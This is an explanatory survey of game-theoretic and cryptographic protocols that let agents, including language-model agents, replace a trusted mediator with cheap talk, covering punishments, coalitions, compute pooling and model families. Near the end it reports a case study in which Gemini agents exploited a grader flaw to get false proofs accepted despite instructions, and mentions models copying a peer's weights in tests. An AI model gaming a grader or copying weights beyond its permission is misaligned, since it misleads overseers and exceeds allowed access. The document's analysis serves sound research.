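*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* considers two ways to assign an action to an agent that never chooses one. The rules of the game can fix a default action, or, following Aumann and Hart, each agent can leave a kind of will, with instructions for what to do if the conversation never ends. These instructions can depend on everything the agent has heard.

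Each honest agent can write the punishment into its will, so a deviator that stalls the conversation gets the punishment instead of the agreed outcome. The protocol has to ensure that either all the honest agents finish or none do, because a punishment may fail if only some of them carry it out. The last two rows of the table assume wills because, with default actions, a punishment strategy helps only if the default is the punishment.

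It is hard to see who could carry out such a will, because if a message can take any length of time, no one can ever be certain that it won't arrive. In practice, the executor would need a deadline, and an honest agent with a slow connection could miss it. A deadline is safe only if the agents know how late an honest message can be, which amounts to assuming that messages arrive in rounds.

### Envelopes and ballot boxes

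Physical devices can solve the problem of who reveals a share first. Lepinski and colleagues combine cryptography with ideal envelopes, which hide their contents until someone opens them. The method requires that nobody can open an envelope until all the envelopes have reached their recipients.

The agents follow Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's protocol until only the final shares remain. They then take these steps:

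1. Each agent puts its final shares in envelopes, encoded with enough redundancy that others can check them without learning them, and lays the envelopes on the table.
2. The agents open a random selection of the envelopes to check that the rest contain correct shares.
3. If the check succeeds, they exchange all the remaining envelopes at once.
4. If it fails, they destroy the envelopes, exclude the agent responsible, and start again without it.

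The remaining agents don't punish the excluded agent because they don't know who else belongs to the coalition, and an action that hurts one member may help another. If several coalition members cheat, the other agents exclude them one at a time until those left can finish.

Lepinski and colleagues claim that this works against any number of deviators, and that a coalition gains nothing it couldn't gain with a trusted mediator. Unlike the theorems in the first table, their claim covers cases where the original agreement was open to collusion. But the 2004 paper only sketches the argument informally and defers the full proofs.

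*Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2008) uses identical sealed ballots instead of cryptography, along with a ballot box that shuffles them into an order nobody knows. The agents encode their private information in ballots, five for each bit, and hand them to a public mediator. The mediator shuffles and opens ballots in a prescribed order until the remaining ballots contain the results. Everyone can see whether it follows the instructions, and it never learns a secret. The number of operations is proportional to the size of the mediator's calculation.

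The agents do nothing after handing in their ballots, so they can't use the procedure to signal to one another. Izmalkov and colleagues show why this matters with a two-player game in which a designer wants a lottery over five outcomes that gives each player 5 on average. In an earlier protocol by Krishna, one player privately shuffles five sealed packets of instructions and the other picks one. But the first player can put the two best packets on top and the second can pick one of those, which an inspector couldn't detect by opening all five packets. Each player then averages 7.5, and neither can gain by abandoning the plan.

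The robustness theorems don't cover this case, in which the whole group colludes against the designer. A ballot box stops the players from steering the lottery, but they can still meet elsewhere and agree to ignore the result.

Software agents have no obvious equivalent of these devices. A recipient can copy a file and open it unseen. Encrypting the files leaves the same problem with the keys, because one agent still has to release its key first. A server could hold all the keys and release them together, but the agents would then have to trust it as they would a mediator.

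Izmalkov and colleagues reject computers as a substitute for ballots for similar reasons. A manufacturer can hide a different program inside a machine, and an attacker may be able to alter it remotely. Computers also leak information about what they are processing, and researchers have reconstructed cryptographic keys by measuring a machine's current or its electromagnetic radiation. The agents' owners could shuffle paper ballots for them, but agents that only exchange data can't watch the shuffle and would have to rely on someone's report that it was fair.

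## Will agents carry out the punishments that the protocols rely on?

An empty threat is one that an agent wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. Geffner and Halpern give an example in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*. Alice tells Bob to give her a dollar or she will destroy the world. If he pays and she leaves the world alone, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because Bob would lose everything by refusing and Alice never has to act. But if Bob refused, Alice would have no reason to destroy the world.

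Nash equilibrium allows empty threats because it requires each agent's plan to be its best choice only in situations that arise when everyone keeps to the agreement. Sequential equilibrium requires the plan to be the agent's best choice after any sequence of events, including those that should never occur, given what the agent would believe at that point. These beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs agents would hold if everyone made occasional mistakes and the mistakes became ever rarer.

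The guarantees against coalitions of fewer than half the agents don't ensure that agents would want to carry out the punishments. Abraham et al. and Heller both prove that their protocols are versions of Nash equilibrium, so the protocols may rely on empty threats.

### Punishments that hurt the punishers

In the secret-bit game, five agents each name a bit, and the punishment is for everyone to name 0. An agent that knows nothing about the secret bit and expects the other four to name 0 averages −1 if it also names 0. If it names 1 instead, it averages −1/2, just as a deviator would. So everyone naming 0 isn't an equilibrium.

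In a better punishment for this game, agents 1 and 2 name 0 and the other three name 1. Some agent is then always wrong, so each agent averages −1/2, and no agent can change that by switching alone. Two deviators that don't know the bit can't average more than −1/2 either, so the new threat deters them just as effectively as the old one.

The theorem in Ben-Porath's 2003 article, *Cheap Talk in Games with Incomplete Information*, requires the punishment to be an equilibrium in which every player expects less than under the agreement, whatever private information that player holds. Abraham and colleagues require only that the punishment hurt the deviators. Their theorem therefore covers more games, but the punishers may not want to carry out the punishment.

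Ben-Porath later published a *Correction to "Cheap talk"*, but Geffner and Halpern explain that it repairs his proof only for more than three players. It doesn't cover three players, the smallest group in which a single deviator is in the minority.

His theorem also assumes that every combination of private information is possible. *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) shows that without this assumption, some agreements that a mediator can sustain as Nash equilibria can't be sequential equilibria. For example, an agreement might rely on the mediator to order a punishment when two agents' reports can't both be true, but the agents who receive the order may not want to obey it.

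The designer needs to know the deviators' payoffs to tell whether a threat would deter them. For the threat to be credible, someone must also be willing to carry it out, and checking this requires knowing the punishers' payoffs, including any private loss from punishing.

### When no punishment is strong enough

Immunity can make a punishment impossible, as it did for the single honest agent facing six others. If n is more than k + t but at most k + 2t, at most t agents remain to punish a group of k + t, and in a (k,t)-robust agreement that few agents can't hurt the others.

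Abraham and colleagues print the upper limit on n as 2k + t, which is too high when k is larger than t. With k = 1 and t = 0, the printed range would include two-player Chicken, where one driver can punish the other by daring. The guarantee for coalitions of fewer than half the players requires n > 2k + 3t, so this argument never rules out the punishment that the guarantee needs.

### Finding out who cheated

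Agents may not need to punish a cheater if they can identify it and continue without it. Laclau and colleagues show how four agents can identify a single cheater. But if two of five agents lie, pooled shares can make an honest agent look guilty.

The agents run eleven versions of the protocol. One lets everyone talk to everyone. In each of six others, one pair of agents never talks directly, and the other two agents carry the pair's messages in scrambled pieces. In each of the last four, one agent never speaks. The agents use the unrestricted version if it shows no sign of cheating. Otherwise, they use the first of the six pair versions that shows none.

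If all seven of these versions show signs of cheating, the agents report every message they sent or received in them. Suppose agent 1 claims to have sent one message and agent 2 claims to have received another. Either could be lying. But somebody also cheated in the version where agents 1 and 2 never talk directly, and in that version the cheat's report must conflict with agent 3's or agent 4's. Honest agents' reports never conflict, so the agent that contradicts two others is the cheat. If no reports conflict, the reports reveal who broke the rules. The group then uses the version in which the cheat never spoke, and nobody has to carry out a punishment that would leave them worse off.

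The method relies on only one agent cheating. Two colluding agents could support each other's false reports, and the two honest agents would not have a majority.

### Protection without punishment

Geffner and Halpern prove that cheap talk among n agents can replace a mediator in k-resilient sequential equilibrium if n > 3k when messages arrive in rounds, or n > 4k when they can take any length of time. In such an equilibrium, no coalition of at most k agents has a plan that all its members expect to benefit from, at any point in the game, including after somebody has deviated. Coalition members are assumed to pool what they have seen and share the same beliefs. With a single deviator and messages in rounds, the protocol needs four agents, whereas an earlier result by Gerardi required five.

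The protocol needs no punishment because the honest agents can correct false shares, finish the calculation and act on their recommendations whatever a coalition does. This is enough for Nash equilibrium, but an agent that discovers another agent's deviation may no longer trust the calculation to work.

The problem appears in a game adapted from Geffner and Halpern, in which four agents each pick a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 0 if at least three different numbers appear, and 1 otherwise. The agents agree to play the numbers a mediator gives them, which are all different. No agent can gain by deviating alone, because the other three have already picked three different numbers. If the agents replace the mediator with talk and agent 4 receives contradictory messages, it knows that another agent has cheated, so it may suspect that agents 1 and 2 have the same number. It then has nothing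 to lose by guessing that number and picking it too.

Geffner and Halpern solve this by giving the agents what they call paranoid beliefs. Members of any coalition of up to k agents believe that outsiders have lied only to them, and that the lies contain no information. The coalition therefore expects the outsiders to finish the calculation correctly among themselves. Agent 4 then expects the other three numbers to differ and has no reason to disobey.

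Sequential equilibrium also requires the beliefs to come from some pattern of rare mistakes. Contradictory messages might come from one early lie between outsiders that spread, or from several later lies told directly to the coalition. Geffner and Halpern assume that early mistakes are far rarer than later ones, so the coalition always favours the second explanation. When messages can be late, Geffner and Halpern also have every agent correct its past lies before it finishes, so an agent that is stuck can expect to receive its recommendation eventually.

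The theorem shows that agents could consistently hold these beliefs, but real agents might not. When an agent sees several contradictions, it may find one early lie more plausible than several separate ones. Designers who want the guarantee would have to make sure agents interpret errors in the required way.

### Two players who can only threaten each other

Two players can use cryptography to draw recommendations, but one may learn its recommendation first and then stop cooperating. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proposed that the other player respond by holding the deviator to the lowest payoff it can, even if this lowers its own payoff. A player that would lose by punishing may not carry out the threat.

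*Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) proves that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. The following game is adapted from the paper's construction.

| | X | Y | Z | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | −10, −10 | 2, 2 |
| B | −10, −10 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| C | 4, 1 | −10, −10 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
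| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to stay out and get 3 each. A mediator can do better with 39 cards, of which twelve each read AX, AY and BY, and one each reads BZ, CX and CZ. The row player then averages about 3.26 and the column player about 3.54, and neither gains by disobeying. (In the printed construction, staying out pays so much that a player with a bad recommendation would disobey the mediator. The payoffs here avoid this.)

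Suppose a protocol replaces the mediator and the row player learns it should play C. The column player is equally likely to play X or Z, so the row player expects a payoff of 2.5, which is less than it would get if both stayed out. It therefore waits until the last chance to talk and sends the column player its entire record of the conversation, including its own random choices.

The column player could threaten to ignore this message and follow its own recommendation. But if that recommendation is X and the row player will play C, the column player would rather switch to Z and get 2 instead of 1. The row player would then prefer B, the column player would respond with Y, and so on. Both staying out is the only outcome from which neither wants to switch. The row player therefore gets 3 by revealing its record.

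The general proof uses the same deviation. Once one player has revealed everything it knows, the players have no hidden correlation left to use. Without empty threats, they can only play a Nash equilibrium or a lottery over several. A player therefore gains by revealing the record whenever a recommendation is worth less to it than its worst Nash equilibrium. Changing who learns its recommendation first doesn't prevent this, and neither does releasing the recommendations gradually, because the player can wait until both are known.

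Hubáček and colleagues also prove that a protocol based on oblivious transfer can replace the mediator without empty threats if every recommendation is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Players can then gain at most a negligible amount by cheating, because the others respond by switching to the cheat's worst Nash equilibrium. The four cards in Chicken meet this condition. A driver told to yield expects about 4.67, while its worst Nash equilibrium gives it 2. In that equilibrium the punisher dares and the cheat yields, and neither would gain by changing its move.

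### Agreeing to skip the punishment

A punishment can be an equilibrium and still not happen, because the agents may agree to abandon it. Game theorists call this renegotiation. In the secret-bit game, suppose two deviators send false shares in a decoy round. The punishment gives each of the five agents a payoff of −1/2. But they all still hold shares of the bit, so they could forgive the deviation and start again, which would give each of them 1, including the deviators.

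Punishment doesn't deter cheating if the deviators expect the others to forgive them and start again. They then lose nothing by cheating in a decoy round. In a real round they learn the bit, and can refuse to start again and leave the others to guess, which gives them an average payoff of at least 1.5. If half the rounds are real, the average payoff from cheating is at least 1.25, compared with 1 for honesty.

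Agents may still abandon a punishment that meets Ben-Porath's condition. No agent wants to abandon it alone, because it is an equilibrium, but they would all prefer to abandon it together, because it leaves everyone worse off. The punishment in Chicken is safer because the punisher gets 7 while the cheat gets 2, so the punisher has no reason to forgive.

Hubáček and colleagues allow for further conversation after a protocol has finished, since real agents can rarely be sure that nobody will send another message. Their test covers what one player can gain from this extra conversation, but not whether both players would rather cancel a punishment, so a protocol can pass the test and still be open to renegotiation.

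### Agents built to punish

Developers could program software agents to punish any deviation, even when doing so harms them, and to reject every offer to start again. Such an agent would carry out a threat that a rational agent would abandon, so the threat wouldn't be empty.

A threat of punishment deters only agents that know about it. An agent's owner wants others to believe that the agent will punish cheating, but also wants to avoid the losses that punishing would bring if somebody cheats anyway. So the owner has a reason to promise punishment but install a program that forgives, which makes the promise itself cheap talk. Publishing the program helps only if others can check that the agent is running it. Deposits held by a smart contract would replace the promise with a financial commitment.

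If such checks were possible, they would only have to show potential deviators that enough other agents will punish them. The punishers wouldn't need to inspect the deviators' programs. This is easier than proving that every agent will follow the protocol. The checks are harder with language models, whose developers train their behaviour instead of writing it out as rules. Even an agent with clear instructions to punish might give in when the others explain that they would all be better off starting again.

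An agent that never forgives is also dangerous when it makes a mistake. If it takes a corrupted message for a lie, its punishment will harm innocent agents and itself. Agents could also use binding threats for extortion. If Alice could prove that she had built a machine that would destroy the world unless Bob paid her, her threat would be credible, and Bob would have to pay.

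## What changes when agents can pool their compute?

Pooling compute barely helps a coalition break well-chosen encryption. Compute is more useful as a bribe, because the coalition can offer it to members who would otherwise lose by colluding. If one party controls the machines on which several agents run, it may not need to break encryption or bribe anyone.

### Breaking codes

The security of protocols that resist coalitions of fewer than half the agents doesn't depend on any calculation being hard. If a coalition holds too few shares, those shares fit every possible secret equally well, so more compute can't reveal the right one. More compute doesn't help a coalition forge a seal either, because the only way to test a guess is to send the false share. Compute matters only if the agents create their private channels by encrypting messages, as they usually would on the internet.

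Protocols that tolerate coalitions of half the agents or more depend on a limit on the coalition's compute. Abraham and colleagues base them on oblivious transfer, which is possible if certain functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse without a secret key. The functions must be hard to reverse even when the whole coalition pools its compute.

Suppose a key has 128 bits, and the best attack is to try the keys one by one. If m equal agents divide the keys among them, they finish m times sooner. Each bit doubles the number of keys, so the work per agent is

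2¹²⁸ / m = 2^(128 − log₂ m).

Pooling compute among m agents removes log₂ m bits of security. Two agents remove one bit, 1,000 agents remove about 10, and a million remove about 20. An agent that tests a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every key, and 1,000 such agents would still need about 10¹⁶ years.

The coalition usually has much less time than that, because a stolen recommendation is useful only until everyone has acted. If the conversation lasts an hour, the 1,000 agents have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the key. They could record the messages and decrypt them years later, but this would help only if the agents' private information were still valuable. The honest agents can cancel the advantage of 1,000 colluders by making their keys ten bits longer.

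This arithmetic assumes that the attack divides perfectly among the agents. For the codes behind oblivious transfer, the best known attacks are faster than trying every key, so designers use longer keys. Sharing the work still makes such an attack at most about m times faster. A coalition is more dangerous if it uses its compute to discover a better attack. That could remove far more than ten bits of security, and a single agent might then be able to carry out the attack.

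### Opening a message early

Time-lock puzzles are more vulnerable to fast hardware than to pooled compute. Such a puzzle hides a message behind a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one. In a common design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors it doesn't know. A thousand agents can't divide these steps among them, so they are no faster than one. But an agent whose chip does each step twice as fast opens the message in half the time.

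In Hubáček and Yeo's deposit scheme, both players' reports on each other should reach the smart contract at the same moment. If one player had to report first, the other could use its own pending report as a threat and demand money for returning the deposit. Channels that guarantee simultaneous messages are hard to build, so they use encryption and time-lock puzzles instead. They prove that their results still hold for players with limited computing power.

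Agents could also use puzzles to seal their shares in the secret-bit game, where everyone must send at once. Suppose they have ten minutes to send their shares, and each puzzle takes an hour on an ordinary machine. If the other agents send their shares at the start, a coalition with a machine eight times as fast can open them in seven and a half minutes. It then knows whether the round is real before it sends its own shares, so decoy rounds no longer deter it from cheating. This attack is an inference from how the puzzles work, not a result of Hubáček and Yeo's.

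Ten extra bits make a key about 1,000 times harder to find and add very little work for honest agents. Designers can make the puzzles longer too, but a puzzle that takes an attacker 1,000 times longer also takes an honest solver 1,000 times longer. Designers therefore need to know the speed of the fastest machine that any coalition member can use, while the coalition's total compute hardly matters.

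### Paying for collusion with compute

Suppose that if agents A and B deviate together from an agreement, A would gain 5 and B would lose 1. B has no reason to take part, but if A gives B computing time worth 2, both gain.

| Change from the agreement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation without a payment | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Deviation with a payment of 2 | +3 | +1 | +4 |

Any payment between 1 and 5 would work. It doesn't change the total, so payments can leave every member better off only if the coalition gains in total. A designer who expects them must therefore make sure that, for every coalition K of at most k agents and every joint plan τ,

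Σ [uᵢ(K:τ) − uᵢ(σ)] ≤ 0, summing over i in K.

An agreement that meets this condition is also k-resilient, because the members can't all gain if their total gain isn't positive. The condition is weaker than strong k-resilience.

Cheap talk should preserve such an agreement without extra agents. If n > 3k, a coalition can't achieve more in the conversation than it could with the mediator, so its total gain is no greater. If the protocol relies on punishment, cheating in the conversation lowers each deviator's expected payoff, and therefore the total. This is an inference, because Abraham and colleagues prove their theorems only for ordinary and strong resilience.

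Compute can be harder to account for than money because the same machine may be worth more to one agent than to another. Suppose a deviation raises A's payoff by 1 and lowers B's by 1.5, for a combined loss of 0.5. A has spare machines, and lending them to B would lower A's payoff by 0.5 and raise B's by 2. If A lends B the machines in return for help with the deviation, each gains 0.5. If B had money, the pair would do better to trade machines for money without deviating, because the deviation still loses them 0.5 in total. But if B can offer only its help, the loan makes the deviation worthwhile, and the designer has to add the value the loan creates to the coalition's total gain.

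B also has to trust A to pay, because A can refuse once B has deviated. If A pays first, B can keep the compute and stick to the agreement. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies players who can make binding promises before a game. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. Each player promises to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates. A player that defects alone now gains 1 from the game but forgoes the payment of 1, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

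Coalition members could use similar promises to stop one another from betraying the coalition, which would undermine defences that rely on betrayal. In the game with three pirates, Geffner and Tennenholtz broke up a pair of defectors by letting either of them betray the other and take all 300 coins instead of 150. If each first makes a binding promise to pay the other 200 coins if it betrays the other, a betrayer keeps only 100, so neither wants to betray the other.

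Binding promises can also lower the players' total payoff. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this result of Jackson and Wilkie with a version of Chicken whose best outcome gives the row driver 1 and the column driver 2. The row driver can promise to pay the column driver 20 if that outcome occurs. The promise makes daring the row driver's better choice whatever the column driver does, so the column driver yields. The row driver then gets 2 and the column driver gets 0, so their total falls from 3 to 2.

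Geffner and colleagues avoid this by having players commit to small payments over several rounds, and any player can end the bargaining after each round. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, players who start from a Nash equilibrium can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves them all better off than at that equilibrium. Their payments are in units of payoff, but agents could also promise compute an hour at a time, so it is safest to assume that a coalition can reach its highest total.

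Such promises still need someone to enforce them. Hubáček and Yeo describe how an extortionist can use a smart contract to commit itself, by locking up money that it loses if it doesn't do what it said. A coalition could probably do the same for bribes, but the contract is public, so it would leave evidence of the collusion.

### Who controls the machines

Abraham and colleagues assume that nobody can intercept the agents' messages. In practice, the machines the agents run on must be private too. Suppose five agents want protection against any two of them colluding, so three shares reveal a secret, and three of the agents run on one company's server. Whoever controls the server can copy their shares from its memory and work out every recommendation. Encrypting messages on the way to the server doesn't prevent this, because the agents decrypt them there. The operator can also change what the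 agents send and sign it with their keys, so an agreed list of public keys doesn't help either.

The operator is then effectively a mediator that nobody chose. In Chicken, for example, it could charge the row driver to see the card.

Under the thresholds, all the agents on one operator's machines count as a coalition, even if none of them is trying to collude. If the operator's goals are unknown, those agents count as Byzantine. Seven agents with a punishment strategy can then resist only one rational deviator if the operator runs one of the seven, and none if it runs two.

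Adding agents doesn't make cheap talk more resistant to collusion if they run on the same few machines. If two operators run 100 agents between them, one operator controls at least half, so cheap talk has no general guarantee without cryptography, just as with only two agents. This inference applies Abraham and colleagues' thresholds to shared machines and is not one of their theorems.

Pooling compute can itself create this problem. If A compensates B by letting it run on A's machines, A can read B's shares and alter its messages. A then doesn't need B's consent to cheat and doesn't have to split the gain. The limit on total gain no longer protects the agreement, which needs strong resilience instead. Some processors encrypt an agent's memory so that the machine's operator can't access it, but the agents must then trust the processor's manufacturer.

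### Is the protocol worth its cost?

Honest agents need compute too, and a long protocol takes more of it than asking a mediator. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) studies games in which each agent chooses a program, and the agent's payoff depends partly on the resources the program uses. In one example, an agent must say whether a large number is prime. It wins $2 if it is right, loses $1,000 if it is wrong, and gets $1 if it declines to answer. The agent should always work out the answer if computing doesn't reduce its payoff, but it should decline if computing does and the number is large enough.

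Halpern and Pass point out that if running a protocol lowers agents' payoffs more than using the mediator does, it can't replace the mediator in every game, because in some games following the mediator is worthwhile but running the protocol isn't. In Chicken, for example, if the conversation lowers each driver's payoff by more than the 7/12 of a point that the four cards add, both would do better to randomise independently.

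Even if the protocol is worth the compute it uses, an agent may save compute by skipping parts of it. When everyone is honest, checking the others' shares never finds anything. Suppose a check lowers an agent's utility by 0.001 and a missed lie lowers it by 2. The check is worthwhile only if the agent expects a lie more than once in 2,000 checks. But if all the agents skip their checks, an agent can lie without being caught. Halpern and Pass note that if agents always prefer less computation, a protocol can replace the mediator in all such games only if no other way to get the result takes less computation. But they think it is natural to assume that agents ignore small differences in computation.

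Agents may also try to use fewer random numbers. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, a player's payoff is reduced more for using a program that randomises than for using one that always makes the same move. Each player then does better with a fixed move that beats the other's most likely one. But with any pair of fixed moves, at least one player would do better by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. In secret sharing, a dealer that stopped randomising would reveal the secret. In the earlier example, if the dealer always used 5 as its slope, the first agent could subtract 5 from its share of 2 and get −3, which wraps around at 7 to 4, the secret.

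Lowering an agent's payoff for the computation it uses can also protect an agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, an agent that wants to defect in the last round needs memory to count the rounds. Copying the other player's previous move takes no memory in Halpern and Pass's model. In their example, each player gets 3 per round from mutual cooperation, and an agent can gain an extra 2 by defecting at the end. If there are 50 rounds and each counts 10% less than the one before, deducting just over 0.01 for using memory is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

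By the same reasoning, an agent will ignore a small gain from cheating if the compute needed to change its strategy is worth more than the gain. In the 20-round version of the secret-bit protocol, cheating gains at most two millionths, which is probably worth less than the compute needed to work out how to cheat. But an agent has to work that out only once. If developing a cheating program takes compute worth 1 and the program gains two millionths per conversation, the agent breaks even after 500,000 conversations. If 1,000 agents share the program and split the compute needed to develop it, each breaks even after only 500 conversations.

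Protection that depends on a penalty for computing also weakens as computers get faster. If a deviation gains 2 but the computation it needs carries a penalty of 3, nobody will try it. A computer twice as fast reduces the penalty to 1.5, and the deviation becomes profitable. Halpern and Pass therefore define a robust equilibrium as one that survives any increase in speed up to a chosen limit. They also give each coalition its own computing penalty, which need not be the sum of its members' penalties. A designer can use this to model a coalition that computes more efficiently together, or one that has a larger penalty because it is hard to coordinate.

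The conversation can save a deviator work. For example, the messages might reveal the factors of a large number that the deviator would otherwise need weeks to find. Halpern and Pass's main theorem is that, under mild assumptions about payoffs, a protocol can replace the mediator in essentially every game where computation lowers an agent's payoff if and only if it satisfies a form of cryptographic security. Roughly, anything a deviator can do with the conversation, it could also have done with the mediator using about the same amount of computation. Assuming that agents are rational therefore doesn't make such a protocol easier to design, though it may if the designer knows more about the games, for instance that agents dislike being caught cheating.

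### When honest work is wasted

Halpern and Pass also let an agent's payoff depend on how much computation the others use, as when only the first to finish is rewarded. Google DeepMind observed such a race in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately, and read every successful submission in a shared library.

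After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted answers to the other 34 problems. Clark reports how the agents divided:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
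| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Once the grader accepted an answer, the problem left the pool, so agents still working on an honest proof had wasted their compute. Some of the hesitant ones switched to cheating after losing problems this way. Some also decided the warning against cheating was a bluff, because they had seen the grader accept false proofs.

The agents weren't running a cheap-talk protocol, and the cheats weren't pooling compute. Clark describes a single run, so the shares don't indicate how often agents would abandon a protocol. But some agents stopped following a rule when honest work brought no reward and nobody punished the cheats. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it. They could complain, but they couldn't remove the false proofs or penalise the cheats, and nobody was monitoring their reports during the run.

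## What changes when agents run copies of the same weights?

The theorems about cheap talk depend on the number of agents and assume that each agent decides for itself. But anyone who has a copy of a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run many agents from them. Agents that run the same weights, or close derivatives of them, form a model family. The number of agents can then be misleading, because one owner can control several agents in a group, and copies that belong to different owners may deviate together without arranging it.

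### One owner in several seats

Suppose eight agents with separate owners are about to talk, and a ninth owner joins with s copies of its own agent, making a group of 8 + s. Without a punishment strategy, the guarantee requires 8 + s > 3s, so four copies are enough to break it. With a punishment strategy, it requires 8 + s > 2s, so the owner needs eight copies to break it.

In *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, Geffner and Halpern mention that coalitions are worth studying because one person can maintain several identities on a blockchain. An agreed list of public keys doesn't prevent this, because one owner can register many keys. A test of ability doesn't either, because a copy passes any test that the original passes. The group could demand a deposit for each seat, but an owner whose copies escape detection gets the deposits back and loses only the use of the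 money in the meantime. Proof of who owns each agent would work better, but it requires a registrar that everyone trusts. In tests, language models have also copied a peer's weights, so extra copies might appear without any owner deciding to make them.

### Counting families instead of seats

If the agents know which of them run the same weights, they can count families of copies instead of individual agents. Suppose nine agents are divided among a few families, each with a single owner, and no two owners collude. The owners are then the players, and the usual cheap-talk theorems apply to them directly.

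| Family sizes | Deviators, with each family as one player | What talk needs to replace the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 1 of 2 | Impossible in general without cryptography |
| 5, 3, 1 | 1 of 3 | A punishment strategy |
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 of 4 | Nothing further |
| 6, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 4 | Nothing further |

With families of five and four, the larger family holds a majority. Distributing the shares differently can't fix this, because one of the two families will always hold at least half of them.

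Suppose nine agents belong to three families of five, three and one, and the agents in each family run copies of the same weights. A protocol that treats every agent as a separate player fails, because the five agents in the largest family may collude. A protocol that gives each family one share has to handle only one deviator among three players, but it needs a punishment strategy that any two families can use against the third. If the family of five cheats, the other four agents must be able to leave its owner worse off than under the agreement.

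With four families, the n > 3k rule applies and the group needs no punishment, even if one owner holds six of the nine seats.

Counting families instead of agents can let a minority of agents take over the protocol. In the group with families of five, three and one, the two smaller families hold two of the three shares, so they can take over if their owners collude, even though they have only four of the nine agents. The ordinary protocol would have resisted a coalition of that size. Without cryptography, no protocol can in general resist both the family of five and every coalition of four, because the family and the other four agents make up the whole group, like the two halves in the proof about half the agents.

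The group can still do better than one share per family. Suppose each of the five copies gets one share and each of the other four agents gets two, for a total of 13. Any seven shares are enough to recover a secret. The family of five holds five shares, and any three agents hold at most six, so neither coalition can read the secret. The agents outside either coalition hold at least seven shares and can recover it. Multiplying shared values takes 2 × 6 + 1 = 13 shares, so the full group can do that too. This split protects the calculation against the whole family of five or against any three agents, including the family of three. Like other protocols for coalitions with fewer than half the shares, it needs either a punishment or a broadcast channel with seals.

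### Listing the possible coalitions

Cryptographers have a general rule for such cases. The designer lists every set of agents that might collude, and this list is called an adversary structure. Hirt and Maurer introduced it for secure computation in 1997. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, summarise which lists a group can withstand without relying on hard computational problems:

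- If colluders follow the protocol and only pool what they learn, no two listed coalitions may cover the whole group.
- If colluders may do anything, no three may cover it.
- If colluders may do anything, but the group has a broadcast channel and accepts a tiny chance of error, it is again enough that no two cover it.

The familiar thresholds are the special case where the list contains every set of up to k agents. Two of these sets can cover the group when n is at most 2k, and three can when n is at most 3k. For the nine seats, the list might instead contain only the families. Two families cover everyone if their sizes are five and four, and three do if their sizes are five, three and one. If there are four families, no three cover everyone.

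The protocols rest on an idea from Hirt and Maurer's *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, in which several agents together play a single player. Fitzi and colleagues apply it to coalitions that may do anything. If the list has at most three coalitions and they together leave out at least one agent, that agent can safely act as the mediator. If the list is longer, the designer divides it into four parts and builds four smaller protocols, each of which resists the coalitions in three parts and ignores the fourth. Each smaller protocol then plays one player in a four-player protocol that resists a single deviator. Whichever coalition forms can corrupt only the smaller protocol that ignored it, so at most one of the four players misbehaves. With four families, each family in effect plays one player.

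Fitzi and colleagues also distinguish coalitions whose members only leak information to an attacker from coalitions whose members the attacker controls. Three players can withstand an attacker who either reads the first player's information or controls one of the other two. A coalition that only leaks could be a model family whose developer records its conversations but never alters them. Protocols take more steps as the list of possible coalitions grows, and for some lists every protocol takes an impractical number. A list of a few model families is short enough to avoid this.

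The idea of treating similar machines as a single risk predates language models. In *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions*, Desmedt, Wang and Burmester (2005) note that the ILOVEYOU virus spread only to Windows machines, so a hacker who can break into one machine can break into others on the same platform almost as easily. They give each platform a colour and let the attacker take over any number of machines, as long as those machines have at most k colours in total. With c colours in the group, the condition that no three coalitions cover the group becomes c > 3k, however many machines there are of each colour.

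Desmedt and colleagues apply the idea to messages that must pass through other machines. A message arrives reliably only if no two possible coalitions can together block every route. A second route through the same family therefore adds no protection against that family.

These results all concern secure computation and communication, where the honest parties follow the protocol whatever their payoffs. The theorems about replacing a mediator in games, including Geffner and Halpern's, still limit coalitions by size, and nobody seems to have published a version for arbitrary lists of coalitions. The extension looks straightforward when no three listed coalitions together include every agent, because the honest agents can finish the calculation whatever a coalition does, so the coalition gains nothing it couldn't have gained with the mediator. When only the weaker condition holds, the group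 would also need a punishment that works against every coalition on the list. Both claims are inferences from the existing proofs.

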